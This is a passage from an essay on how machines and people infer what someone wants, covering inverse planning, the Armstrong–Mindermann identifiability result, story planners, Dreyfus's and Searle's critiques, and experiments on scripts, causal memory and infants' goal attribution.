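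This is a good defence of a theory in psychology. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants a machine to find out what John actually wants, because a machine that reasoned as people do would share their misunderstandings.

The planner model allows for bad choices, but only random ones. Suppose a man wants to stop eating chips but often orders them when he sees them on a menu. The model might put the probability that he orders them at 0.3 if he wants to stop and 0.9 if he doesn't. One order favours the explanation that he doesn't want to stop by three to one. Ten orders favour it by about 59,000 to one, because the model treats each lapse as an independent random error. A friend who had watched the same ten dinners might conclude that he has a weakness for chips and would welcome help.

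Researchers can include people's planning weaknesses in the model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how Owain Evans and others included specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred them together with a person's preferences. This works for biases that somebody has already identified and described.

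### Preferences and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't learn both a person's preferences and their errors from behavior without such descriptions, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

A policy, π, is a person's complete pattern of behavior. A reward function, R, represents how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine is given π and has to find a planner and a reward function for which *p*(R) = π.

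Many pairs fit. Define −*p* as the planner that does for any reward function what *p* would do for its opposite. Then −*p* applied to −R gives *p*(R), which is π again. For John, the possibilities include these:

| What John wants | How he plans | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| A decent meal, among other things | Fairly well, with ordinary human mistakes | (*p*, R) |
| The exact opposite | Perversely, so that he keeps failing to get it | (−*p*, −R) |
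| Nothing | He acts the same way whatever he wants | (*p*π, 0) |
| To do whatever he is in fact doing at each moment | He takes the most rewarding action available | (*p*g, Rπ) |

All four explanations predict the same behavior in every restaurant, so watching John for longer can't rule any of them out. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to serve him burnt hamburgers. His complaints would give it no reason to stop, because that explanation predicts them too.

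Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, which is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that this didn't help choose between them. The second pair is about as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. The third and fourth are close to the simplest pairs possible, because any pair has to contain enough information to generate John's whole policy, and these two contain hardly anything else.

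Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the sensible explanation is *more* complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, and even in one person from day to day. They presented this as a conjecture, but the result about the minus signs doesn't depend on it, and that result already leaves a machine unable to tell what John wants from what he wants to avoid. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is very short.

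Inverse planning is still possible, but someone has to supply assumptions about how people plan or what they are likely to want, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Baker and colleagues supplied one when they decided in advance that their aliens preferred short routes. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

Stories are one place to look for these assumptions. A storyteller who writes that John wanted a good dinner but picked the wrong restaurant has already separated John's preference from his error. With enough sentences like this, a machine could learn how people usually distinguish the two. But writing is also behavior, so the proof applies to storytellers too. The machine would have to assume that they generally mean what they write and are right about their characters.

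### Stories in which everyone has a reason

Story generation combines the two approaches, because an author needs events that lead to a particular ending and characters who have their own reasons for taking part. *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning* (Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a planner that considers only the ending. Asked for a story in which Han Solo ends up unconscious, the planner might have Leia pick up a blaster and stun him. Each step is possible, but the reader can't tell why she did it.

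More than a decade before Quixote, Riedl and Young (2004), in *An Intent-Driven Planner for Multi-Agent Story Generation*, described a planner that rejects such stories. Every action has to serve some goal of the character who performs it, and the story has to include a cause for that goal. Their example starts from an ending in which a villain has bribed the President of the United States, and the planner works backwards:

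1. The villain needs money for the bribe, so the planner has the hero give him some.
2. The hero has no reason to do this. The planner examines what the gift would achieve and picks a possible goal for him, that the villain should have the money.
3. Something has to give the hero this strange goal, so the villain coerces him.
4. Coercion works only if the hero is afraid, so the villain first threatens him.
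5. The hero has no money to give, so he robs a bank. This serves the goal he already has and needs no further explanation.

In the second step, the planner identifies what a character could want from an action, as an audience would. Riedl and Young designed it this way because they thought audiences constantly infer characters' intentions. It is a crude form of inverse planning, since it derives possible goals from an action's effects without calculating which is most probable. The planner also stops tracing causes at some point, so in this example the villain wants to bribe the President from the start.

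Riedl and Young later tested a version of the planner on readers, who understood characters' intentions better in its stories than in those from a conventional planner (*Narrative Planning*, 2010). This is good evidence that stories are easier to follow when each action has a visible purpose, although it doesn't show that readers find the purpose by the same steps as the planner.

The planner couldn't have generated John's story, because any plan that a character formed had to succeed. *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level* (Ware, Young and colleagues, 2014) removed this restriction by letting a story contain steps that a character intends but never carries out. In its example, a rancher called Hank steals medicine after a snake bites his son, and dies in a shootout with the sheriff before he can get home. Only his plan to heal the boy explains the theft,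 even though he never carries it out. In John's story, the step he intends but never carries out is eating the hamburger.

People still have to supply these planners with facts about what can give someone a goal, for instance that a frightened man may want to hand over money. Schank's restaurant script begins with a similar fact, that hungry people want to eat.

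## The case that stored structures do not amount to understanding

The Berkeley philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle argued that a machine wouldn't understand what anyone wants, however many facts about people its programmers gave it. Dreyfus thought that scripts depend on skills and concerns that nobody can write down, and he expected programs to fail without them. Searle thought that a program could answer every question about a story correctly and still understand none of it. Better programs could therefore disprove only Dreyfus's argument.

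### What the restaurant script leaves out

In a 1979 introduction reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus attacked Schank's restaurant script. He granted that a programmer could write rules for a restaurant "game", much as the rules of Monopoly describe a simplified property business. Schank could also add common mishaps, such as a missing dish or a mistake in the bill. But Dreyfus pointed out that the jukebox may be too loud, there may be too many flies on the counter, or a customer may order pastrami on white bread with mayonnaise in a New York delicatessen, as a man's girlfriend does in the film *Annie Hall*. He thought people could cope with such situations because they already know how to enter buildings, get what they want and deal with one another.

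Schank answered that storytellers usually mention anything out of the ordinary, so a program can notice it and look for the characters' response. Dreyfus objected that this method relies on the storyteller's understanding. Whoever wrote John's story mentioned the burnt hamburger but not the pattern on the plate, because they already knew which would matter to a customer.

Dreyfus also proposed some questions that no author would bother to answer. Was the waitress wearing clothes when she came to the table? Did she walk forwards or backwards? Did the customer eat with his mouth or his ear? If a program could only reply "I don't know", he thought its correct answers to other questions must have been tricks or lucky guesses.

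What matters also changes from story to story. A passenger who thanks a bus driver is usually just being polite, but the same words could be the point of a story about a man who has never thanked anyone. Dreyfus had said he would count a computer as intelligent only if it could summarise a short story. Schank offered a program that extracted the number of deaths from newspaper reports of accidents. Dreyfus rejected it because its programmers had decided in advance that the deaths were what mattered.

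### Choosing a script

A person may enter a restaurant to make a phone call, hide from the police, collect money for the Mafia or leave a bomb. Schank had suggested marking the restaurant script so that a program wouldn't apply it to a delivery. Dreyfus pointed out that the script would need a similar mark for every other errand. A program could instead assume that everyone who goes in wants to eat, and drop the assumption when no menu arrives. Dreyfus thought this would be more manageable, but it isn't how people read, since they don't expect someone who goes in to leave a bomb to order a meal.

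A reader has to judge which facts about a situation are relevant before choosing a script for it. If a program stores that judgement as another script, it has to choose that script too. Dreyfus described a room with well-dressed babies and new toys, where the occasion could be a birthday party or a beauty contest. To tell which it is, an observer needs to know which details count, but that depends on the occasion.

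Dreyfus found the same difficulty inside each script. His example was a story in which Jack already has a kite and will make his friend take a new one back. A program might explain this with the rule that someone who has a thing doesn't want another one like it. That is false of money, marbles and cookies, so the rule needs exceptions, which the story doesn't state because readers already know them. Those exceptions have exceptions too. One cookie is enough if it is three feet wide, and a thousand marbles would usually be enough, though a child who is mad about marbles may want more. Every rule applies only when everything else is equal, and Dreyfus argued that spelling out what this means would require more rules of the same kind.

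Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they don't work from rules. They have learned how to behave around others by practice, as they learn to swim, and they have feelings and concerns of their own. Someone who wonders how Jack will react can imagine getting a second kite and remember what disappointment is like. Schank had tried to write down the principle that when something bad happens to a person, those who care about them will want to help. Dreyfus doubted that anyone normally consults such a principle before comforting a friend.

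This is a strong argument against trying to list everything people know. It is weaker as an argument that programs must fail, because a program with an incomplete list could still be right most of the time, and people misjudge presents too. Dreyfus also acknowledged that he might be unable to prove his case by example, because describing a piece of background knowledge shows that it can be written down.

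In an early essay that appears on the website Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert complained that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. Papert was criticizing Dreyfus's earlier work, but his complaint has some force here. The regress ends once something responds sensibly to a situation without looking up a rule. Dreyfus thought human skill does this, but his argument doesn't show that only human skill can.

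John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took the difficulty more calmly. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), he recalled that giving programs common sense had seemed hard when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always thought artificial intelligence would probably be a difficult scientific problem.

### The frame problem

McCarthy had already encountered a technical problem related to Dreyfus's objection. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, which is how a system can know what an action leaves unchanged. Despite the name, it isn't about Minsky's frames.

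Suppose a program uses logic to reason about a waitress who carries a hamburger to John's table. It can conclude from a description of what carrying does that the hamburger is now on the table. It also needs to conclude that John is still sitting down, that his money is still in his pocket and that the walls are the same colour, but none of this follows from the description. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements, each specifying that one action doesn't change one fact.

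A general rule that facts stay the same unless an action changes them is much shorter, and logicians have found workable ways to write it. But the program still has to work out what each action changes. Carrying the plate also moves the chips on it, and if the meat is burnt, the waitress's arrival may ruin John's evening. The program can't recheck every stored fact after every step. To skip the irrelevant facts, it has to identify them, which is again the problem Dreyfus raised.

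Early programmers avoided the frame problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they had decided beforehand which few features could matter. In a later article, Dreyfus wrote that nobody had successfully extended these programs to common sense, and that the problem remained unsolved.

### A prediction about neural networks

By 1992 many researchers had turned from written rules to neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus welcomed the change because it fitted his view of skill. A chess beginner follows rules about material and control of the centre, but a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, and he compared that idea to claiming that cyclists ride with invisible training wheels.

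Hubert Dreyfus didn't expect neural networks to acquire common sense. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, predicted that they would fail because of a variation of the problem that had defeated scripts. The brothers told a story, which they called a legend, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well even on photographs it hadn't seen before, until the researchers took some more. All the earlier pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

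A neural network can fit all its examples and still generalise in ways no person would. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus concluded that a network would share people's sense of what counts as similar only if it shared the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialisation.

Language models are a good test of this prediction because they have neither the brain's architecture nor an upbringing. Yet they readily answer the questions about the waitress, and they can explain what is funny about the pastrami sandwich and why a child with one marble might like another while a child with a three-foot cookie probably wouldn't. No programmer listed the exceptions for them, so the prediction was wrong for questions like these.

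Dreyfus's criticism of scripts has held up better. He called it hopeless to put people's background understanding into explicit symbols, and the developers of language models didn't do that. Their networks learned by adjusting the strengths of connections, which is closer to how he thought people acquire skills. He was right that common sense would be extremely hard to write down, but he underestimated how much of it a machine could learn without a human brain or upbringing.

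His defenders could say that the models have had a kind of socialisation, since they learned from what people wrote and usually from people's judgements of their answers. That is reasonable, but it gives up most of the prediction. A model trained on text has read many descriptions of disappointment but, as far as anyone knows, has never felt it, as a child might on being given a second kite.

More seriously, Dreyfus offered the waitress questions as a minimum. He held that a program that failed them understood nothing, but he didn't claim that passing them showed an understanding of restaurants. The Dreyfus brothers also noted that when people are asked what they would do in a conversation described to them, their answers are unreliable and vary with the wording of the description. A waiter who can explain how to calm an angry customer may be hopeless at doing it, and the same could be true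 of a machine.

Dreyfus discussed an episode of *Star Trek* in which a wise statesman called Landru programs a computer to run a society, but can give it only his intelligence and not his wisdom, and it makes everyone miserable. Dreyfus thought the story made no sense, because a computer without Landru's skills, feelings and concerns couldn't understand everyday situations well enough to run a society at all. If he was right, that is reassuring for value alignment, because a machine that shared none of our concerns would be too incompetent to govern us at all. Language models make this much less reassuring, because they can discuss everyday situations competently without a body or a human childhood.

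### The Chinese room

Searle rejected what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, though he accepted using computers to study the mind. His example was Schank's program, applied to a story about a man served a burnt hamburger. He denied that the program understood the story or explained how people understand it.

John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third batch with further rules. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. If a question asks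 whether the man ate the hamburger, he hands out the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a man, a meal or a restaurant.

The argument has four steps:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.
2. Searle is running the right program for answering questions about Chinese stories.
3. He doesn't understand the stories.
4. Running the right program is therefore not enough.

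Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, the same as an adding machine's. In his view, it lacks intentionality, the philosophical term for a mental state being about something. Searle can have thoughts about hamburgers, but a Chinese symbol is to him only a shape that goes with other shapes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the principle as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", which means that rules for arranging symbols don't give the symbols meaning.

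Searle's argument is consistent with a machine passing any test of whether it can explain a routine, infer a hidden goal or foresee what would upset somebody. In his thought experiment, he could pass such tests in Chinese, but he denies that he would then know that John exists or that John wants his dinner.

Searle's argument never depended on scripts. He said that it applied to any computer simulation of the mind. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a later version that has only boxes of symbols and a book of instructions.

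### Replies to Searle

Searle had tried the argument on researchers at several universities, and he answered their replies in the same paper.

| Reply | What its supporters proposed | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does | He could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese |
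| Robot | Put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs | The camera would only send the man more symbols, and he wouldn't know that his answers moved the robot's arms |
| Brain simulator | Copy the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain | The man could copy it by turning taps on a network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand |
| Combination | Do all of this in one robot that behaves just like a person | We would assume that it had a mind until we learned that a man inside was following rules |
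| Other minds | We judge other people by their behavior, so we should judge computers in the same way | The argument is about what we attribute to people, and doesn't depend on how we know they have it |

The systems reply is the most direct, because it challenges the assumption that the man is the one who should understand. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the man who memorises the rules to Mr Hyde, and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions. Minsky also thought one mind could contain two parts with separate experiences, so it wouldn't be surprising if one couldn't follow the other.

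Searle replied that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. The comparison is weak because a stomach can't discuss a story. But he is right that good answers alone can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. McCarthy's side can fairly say that Searle hasn't shown that a man must understand whatever goes on in his head.

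Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, of the University of Sussex, agreed that the man's shuffling of symbols wasn't understanding, but they thought this was because it was isolated from plans, beliefs and preferences, which a sentence can change when a person understands it. In the room, the news that a hamburger is burnt leads only to more symbols. On this view, a system that used the same information to throw the meat away and cook another hamburger would be closer to understanding what John wanted, and it might not need a body.

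Schank conceded that none of his group's programs truly understood stories, and said they lacked real empathy. Unlike McCarthy, he didn't attribute beliefs to thermostats. But he rejected Searle's claim that the programs explained nothing about people, because psychologists had tested the idea of scripts on human subjects and found support for it.

He also asked who in the example does understand Chinese. His answer was the person who wrote the rules, who must have understood the language very well to write them. He thought that neither the man, nor computer hardware, nor the brain considered as a lump of matter understands it.

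### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's answer, that the understanding belongs to the people who wrote the rules, works for SAM because its programmers knew what restaurants were for. It doesn't work for a language model, because nobody wrote the rules it uses to answer questions about burnt hamburgers. Training produced them from the writing of a vast number of people, most of whom understood what they were writing about but didn't know they were helping to build a machine. Anyone who still wants to locate the understanding outside the machine has to credit those writers with rules that none of them knew.

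Searle's argument also applies to language models. His room would now contain a book of numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. The man would turn each Chinese question into numbers, do the calculations and turn the results back into Chinese. He might need thousands of years to produce a single word, and at the end he would know no more Chinese than before. Since Searle assumed that the answers were perfect, no improvement in a model's scores can count against his argument.

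The new version does make Searle's conclusion less obvious. We may feel sure that the room contains only a man, a rulebook and a few piles of paper, but that intuition may be a poor guide to what would exist in a calculation that runs longer than recorded history. A supporter of the robot reply could add that some models now learn from pictures as well as text. Searle's answer to the camera would apply here too, because the man would receive each picture as more numbers.

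Searle thought that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine, and that an artificial one could understand if it had the brain's power to cause mental states. He said that whether anything other than living tissue has that power is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. A chemist could answer the photosynthesis question by checking for sugar, but Searle offered no comparable test for understanding, and under his argument, the machine's answers can't serve as one.

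## What experiments on people show about scripts and goals

In his reply to Searle, Schank said that psychologists had tested scripts on people and found support for them. This was true, but most of the experiments tested how people remember routines, which is different from understanding what someone wants. People might explain why John left the restaurant by consulting a script, by tracing how each event caused the next and what John was trying to do, or by using an ability they had as babies, before they knew any scripts or stories.

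### Listing a routine

Bower and colleagues ran seven experiments on scripts with Californian students. In one, 33 students each listed about 20 things that people generally do at a restaurant. They named 730 actions in all, counting repeats, and only four were actions that nobody else listed. The students most often listed sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving.

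This supports Schank and Abelson's claim that people in the same culture share scripts, but the result is partly due to the instructions, which were to list common actions in their usual order. The lists were also incomplete. Bower and colleagues noted that their restaurant script omits how close the waiter should stand, and that traditional Japanese diners rarely think to mention taking off their shoes. A program that learned scripts from such lists would miss the same details.

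Another 30 students divided stories about routines into parts. In the restaurant story, 20 of them put a boundary after the customer sat down, but nobody put one between the waitress coming over and handing him the menu. Bower and colleagues thought these parts corresponded to goals, with smaller goals inside larger ones. If someone asks a customer why he spoke to the waiter, he can answer with the larger goal, which was to order. Galambos and Black (1981), in *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, similarly sorted the reasons people give for routine actions. Some actions make another action possible, some satisfy the main goal, and some have a reason outside the routine. People who know a script therefore know something about its goals, and evidence that they use scripts doesn't show that they don't use goals.

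### Remembering what the story left out

SAM added unstated events to its record of a story, and people seem to do something similar. In another experiment, students read 18 stories of about eight lines each. One was about John visiting a doctor and another about Bill visiting a dentist, and each mentioned only some of the usual steps. About 20 minutes later, the students wrote down what they remembered. When they had read only one story based on a particular routine, 19% of the actions they recalled were steps that the story hadn't mentioned, compared with 31% when they had read two stories based on the same routine.

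Bower and colleagues then gave 45 other students a list of sentences and asked them to rate whether they had read each one, from 1 (very sure they hadn't) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Sentence | One story about the routine | Two stories | Three stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the story | 5.46 | 5.40 | 5.59 |
| Not in the story, but part of the routine | 3.91 | 4.62 | 4.81 |
| False, though plausible | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

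Some of the mistakes were simple mix-ups, such as attributing John's magazines to Bill. Others involved actions that had little in common except their place in the routine. Students who had read that a hygienist X-rayed Bill's teeth were more inclined to think they had read about a nurse checking John's blood pressure. The researchers hadn't balanced their materials for this comparison, so this result is less certain than the rest.

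SAM stores a separate, completed copy of the script for each story. If people did the same, John's visit and Bill's would be in separate records, and it is unclear why reading about one would cause these mistakes in remembering the other. Bower and colleagues preferred a model in which people record only what each story states, and similar stories share one general routine. The confusion between doctors and dentists also led Schank to break scripts into smaller pieces.

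The false memories also count against the idea that people infer everything from goals. If John saw a doctor, a reader could work out that he arrived at the surgery. But no one needs to read a magazine to get treated, so a reader who expects Bill to read one must know what waiting rooms are like.

### Expecting the next step

People also use routines to reconstruct the order of events. Twelve students studied cards describing the steps of several routines, with four of the twelve steps in each routine out of place, and then tried to put the shuffled cards back in the order they had seen. They put half of the normally placed steps in exactly the position they had seen, but only 18% of the misplaced ones, which they tended to move about halfway back to their usual place in the routine. An earlier version of the experiment failed because every step was out of place, and the students in it mixed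 up the cards again because they remembered that the order had been thoroughly mixed up.

There is less evidence that people use scripts to predict what comes next while they read. If they do, they should read a sentence fastest when it describes the next step in the routine, and more slowly the more steps it skips. Bower and colleagues timed 54 students, who took an average of 2.60 seconds when no step was skipped, 2.73 seconds when one was, and 2.68 seconds when two were. The small advantage for the next step was real, but the times didn't keep rising. Abelson and Lynne Reder had already looked for the effect in two unpublished experiments, of which one was inconclusive and the other mostly counted against it.

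Bower and colleagues suggested that people may closely associate some steps in a script even when they are far apart in time. The size of a tip, for example, depends on the service much earlier in the meal. If so, readers would be following causes as well as the order of the script.

### When something goes wrong

The last of the seven experiments is the most relevant to goals. Bower and colleagues took stories about routines and added interruptions, which affected what the character was trying to do, and irrelevant details, such as the typeface of a menu. The 24 students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. The difference between script actions and irrelevant details was too small to show that it would hold for other stories.

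Students probably remembered what mattered to the character's goal, rather than whatever they didn't expect. The irrelevant details were also unexpected, and the researchers had kept both kinds of addition fairly dull. The results for different kinds of interruption fit this explanation, but they were less certain. Students recalled 60% of obstacles, such as a menu in a language the customer can't read, and 56% of distractions, such as a waiter spilling soup on him. They recalled only 42% of errors, which were minor in these stories, such as a waitress bringing the wrong dish. John's burnt hamburger would count as an error, but he leaves because of it, so readers would probably remember it as well as they would an obstacle.

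This result fits Schank and Abelson's full theory, in which goals explain why a script matters, better than it fits a theory with scripts alone. But Bower and colleagues wrote that their results didn't address questions about goals and plans, such as "Why did he leave the restaurant before he'd eaten?" They doubted that experiments could add much to common sense about such questions, though later psychologists were more optimistic.

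### Causes and goals in memory

Schank proposed that an event matters to a story if it has many causal connections. In 1985, Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek tested this idea by mapping the causes in stories and comparing the maps with what people remembered. They counted one event as a cause of another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first in the circumstances of the story. These causes included physical causes, motives and conditions that make an action possible.

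The more causal connections an event in a story had, the better people remembered it and the more important they judged it to be. They also remembered events better when they were on the chain from the story's beginning to its outcome. Fletcher and Bloom (1988), in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, set out to replicate and explain the memory findings.

One of their stories is about a farmer who wants to get a stubborn donkey into his barn. He thinks his dog's barking would frighten the donkey, but the dog is lazy and won't bark. He asks his cat to scratch the dog, and the cat refuses, so he drops a stone on the cat's tail. The angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the donkey jumps into the barn. No one has a script for this, but the story is easy to follow because each step serves the farmer's original goal.

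Fletcher and Bloom pointed out that a reader can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, and will miss a causal connection if the cause is no longer one of them. They calculated what share of the causal connections in eight stories a reader would notice with different strategies for choosing what to keep in mind. A reader who kept the main topic and the latest ideas related to it in mind would notice 43%. One who kept the latest event that had not yet had a consequence in mind would notice 61%, and also remembering the character's most immediate goal would raise this to 70%. Keeping track of goals would therefore help, although these figures don't show that readers do it.

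Fletcher and Bloom asked 48 students to recall the stories. They assumed that readers always keep in mind the most likely cause of the next sentence. With this assumption, they explained 31% of the variation in how often students recalled each idea. That is a substantial share for such a simple account, but it leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

These studies support Schank and Abelson's causal chains more than their scripts. They suggest that a system could follow an unfamiliar story by working out its causes and goals, as Wilensky's PAM did. However, researchers had to identify the causes themselves before counting them, so the results don't explain how a reader knows that a stone on the tail will make a cat angry.

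### Do stories have a grammar?

Some psychologists thought people also had a general schema for stories. They described it with story grammars, which are sets of rules like those that divide a sentence into a subject and a predicate. A typical grammar divides a story into a setting and one or more episodes. An episode begins with an event that gives the character a goal, continues with attempts to achieve it, and ends with the consequences. As evidence, the psychologists cited experiments in which people recalled some parts of stories better than others and put scrambled events back into the usual order.

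In 1979, Robert Wilensky and John Black, who had worked on the script experiments with Bower, argued that these grammars excluded some real stories and accepted texts that weren't stories. They also thought that a reader can't identify the parts of a story without first understanding what happens. For example, to recognise John's departure as a consequence of the burnt meat, a reader already has to know why he left, so the grammar can't explain it.

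Mandler and Johnson (1980) defended story grammars in a reply called *On throwing out the baby with the bath water*. In *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981), Alan Frisch and Donald Perlis accused Black and Wilensky of misapplying the mathematical theory of grammars and relying on doubtful comparisons with English. Even if these replies are right about the mathematics, they don't show whether people use such a grammar to understand characters' goals.

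Brewer (1982), in *Plan Understanding, Narrative Comprehension, and Story Schemas*, described an experiment more damaging to story grammars. He and Edward Lichtenstein showed people videos of someone carrying out a task, such as setting up a slide projector. Viewers remembered actions that served the goal better than actions that didn't, and main steps better than the small ones inside them. They also tended to recall misplaced actions in their normal positions. Others had credited these same results to story grammars, but the videos were barely stories. Brewer concluded that people had mostly been using their knowledge of plans.

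Brewer thought that stories also need to affect the audience. If a man drives home without trouble while the audience knows that his car is leaking petrol and may explode, people call it a story, even though the man faces no obstacle that he knows of. *Story grammars versus story points* (Wilensky, 1983) likewise focuses on what makes a story worth telling rather than on its form. Neither theory includes a special way for audiences to understand what a character wants.

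More recent research suggests that Brewer's explanation is incomplete. In *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026) had people retell a story on five consecutive days. One story followed the plot of *Cinderella* with different details. Another had the same overall content and was just as coherent, but its plot was unfamiliar. Retellings of the familiar plot changed less from day to day and differed less between people. Knowledge of plans would presumably have helped with both stories, so people seem to remember both plans and familiar plots. The study measured which events people kept and in what order, but not whether they understood the characters' reasons.

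### Scripts in the brain

Psychologists can now look for scripts without relying entirely on what people remember. In *Representation of Real-World Event Schemas during Narrative Perception*, Baldassano, Hasson and Norman (2018) recorded brain activity in 31 people while they followed 16 three-minute stories. Half the stories were about eating in a restaurant and half about catching a flight. Some were film clips, including scenes from *Pulp Fiction* and *Mr. Bean*, and others were recordings of an actor reading.

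The researchers divided each story into four stages. For a restaurant story, these were entering, sitting down with menus, ordering and waiting, and eating. In several brain regions, activity during a stage of one restaurant story resembled activity during the same stage of another, even when one was a film and the other was only speech. The researchers then gave a program the recordings from all but one restaurant story and one airport story, and had it identify which of the two remaining recordings came from the restaurant story. The program was right 83% of the time using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, compared with 50% for random guessing.

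In a further test, 13 other people saw or heard the same stages, but out of order and drawn from different stories. This weakened the shared patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex, which suggests that the region tracks the whole sequence as well as the current scene.

This is good evidence that people represent the type of situation they are following, much as Schank and Abelson supposed, but weaker evidence about goals. Everyone in the restaurant stories was there to be served a meal, and everyone in the airport stories was trying to board a plane, so a pattern for each stage could reflect the routine, the goal of that stage, or both. A better test would include people who enter a restaurant for different reasons, such as a diner and an inspector.

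Restaurants and airports also differ in their contents, which could produce some of the similarities. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory for details* addressed this with invented schemas for wedding rituals. Each ritual appeared equally often under each schema, so the rituals alone couldn't reveal which schema applied. Schema patterns still appeared in several of the same regions. People with stronger schema patterns also remembered the details better.

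Real events often follow more than one routine at once. Bower and colleagues imagined two businessmen who play chess over dinner on a train while negotiating a contract. One of them might lose the game on purpose to help the deal. The researchers thought script theory had no clear way to handle a step in one routine that serves the goal of another.

De Soares, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler version of the problem in *Top-down attention shifts behavioral and neural event boundaries in narratives*. They wrote 16 stories that each combined the routine of a place, such as a restaurant or airport, with the routine of a social event, such as a marriage proposal or a business deal. The two routines moved to a new stage at different sentences. Before hearing a story, some people prepared to listen from a point of view that suited one routine. For example, a restaurant critic would attend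 to the meal, and a wedding planner to the proposal.

In an online experiment with 308 people, each group remembered more of the details that mattered to its point of view. People who attended to the place also put the boundaries between events closer to where the place's routine moved to a new stage, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex shifted in the same way. Attending to the social event didn't shift the boundaries this way, perhaps because people follow proposals and break-ups closely without being told to. They remembered social details better overall, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

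A listener's purpose can therefore affect which script guides their understanding. This supports Dreyfus's point that people have to judge what is relevant before a script can help them. It also shows that people can make this judgement when someone tells them what to look for, and a program could use such instructions too.

Other things besides scripts also divide up experience. Geerligs et al. (2022) describe a widely held theory in which people notice a new event when their predictions become less accurate, for instance because a character's goals or surroundings have changed. But people also notice new events when they expect the change. Another proposal is that people notice a new event by recognising its *type*, which is closer to finding a new script.

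### Babies who expect a direct route

All these people had years of experience with restaurants, plans and stories. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues tested 12-month-olds, who had much less. The babies watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the babies were used to this, the researchers removed the barrier. In some new animations, the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in others it went straight to the larger circle.

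Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These babies looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, which they hadn't seen before. If they had learned only a sequence of movements, the straight path should have surprised them instead. Other babies, who had watched the circle jump when the barrier wasn't in its way, showed no such difference. The first group apparently expected the circle to reach its destination by the shortest available route.

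Scripts can't easily explain this, and babies of that age can't follow a story about why the circle wants company. The result fits inverse planning much better, since adults' judgements of aliens in a maze also depended on which routes were open. But the babies may only have expected movement towards a destination to be efficient, without calculating probabilities or thinking that the circle had beliefs or desires.

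Amanda Woodward tested even younger babies in 1998. Infants of about six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for a different toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They evidently cared more about what the person was reaching for than about how the arm moved. Woodward didn't find the same pattern when a rod or a mechanical claw did the reaching.

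Babies may learn some of this from their own actions. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds, who are too young to grasp well, mittens that stuck to toys so they could pick them up. Babies who had used the mittens responded to someone else's reaching much as older babies had, while those who hadn't yet used them did not. A few minutes of getting toys they wanted apparently helped the babies see what another person wanted, which supports Dreyfus's view that understanding begins with practical skill.

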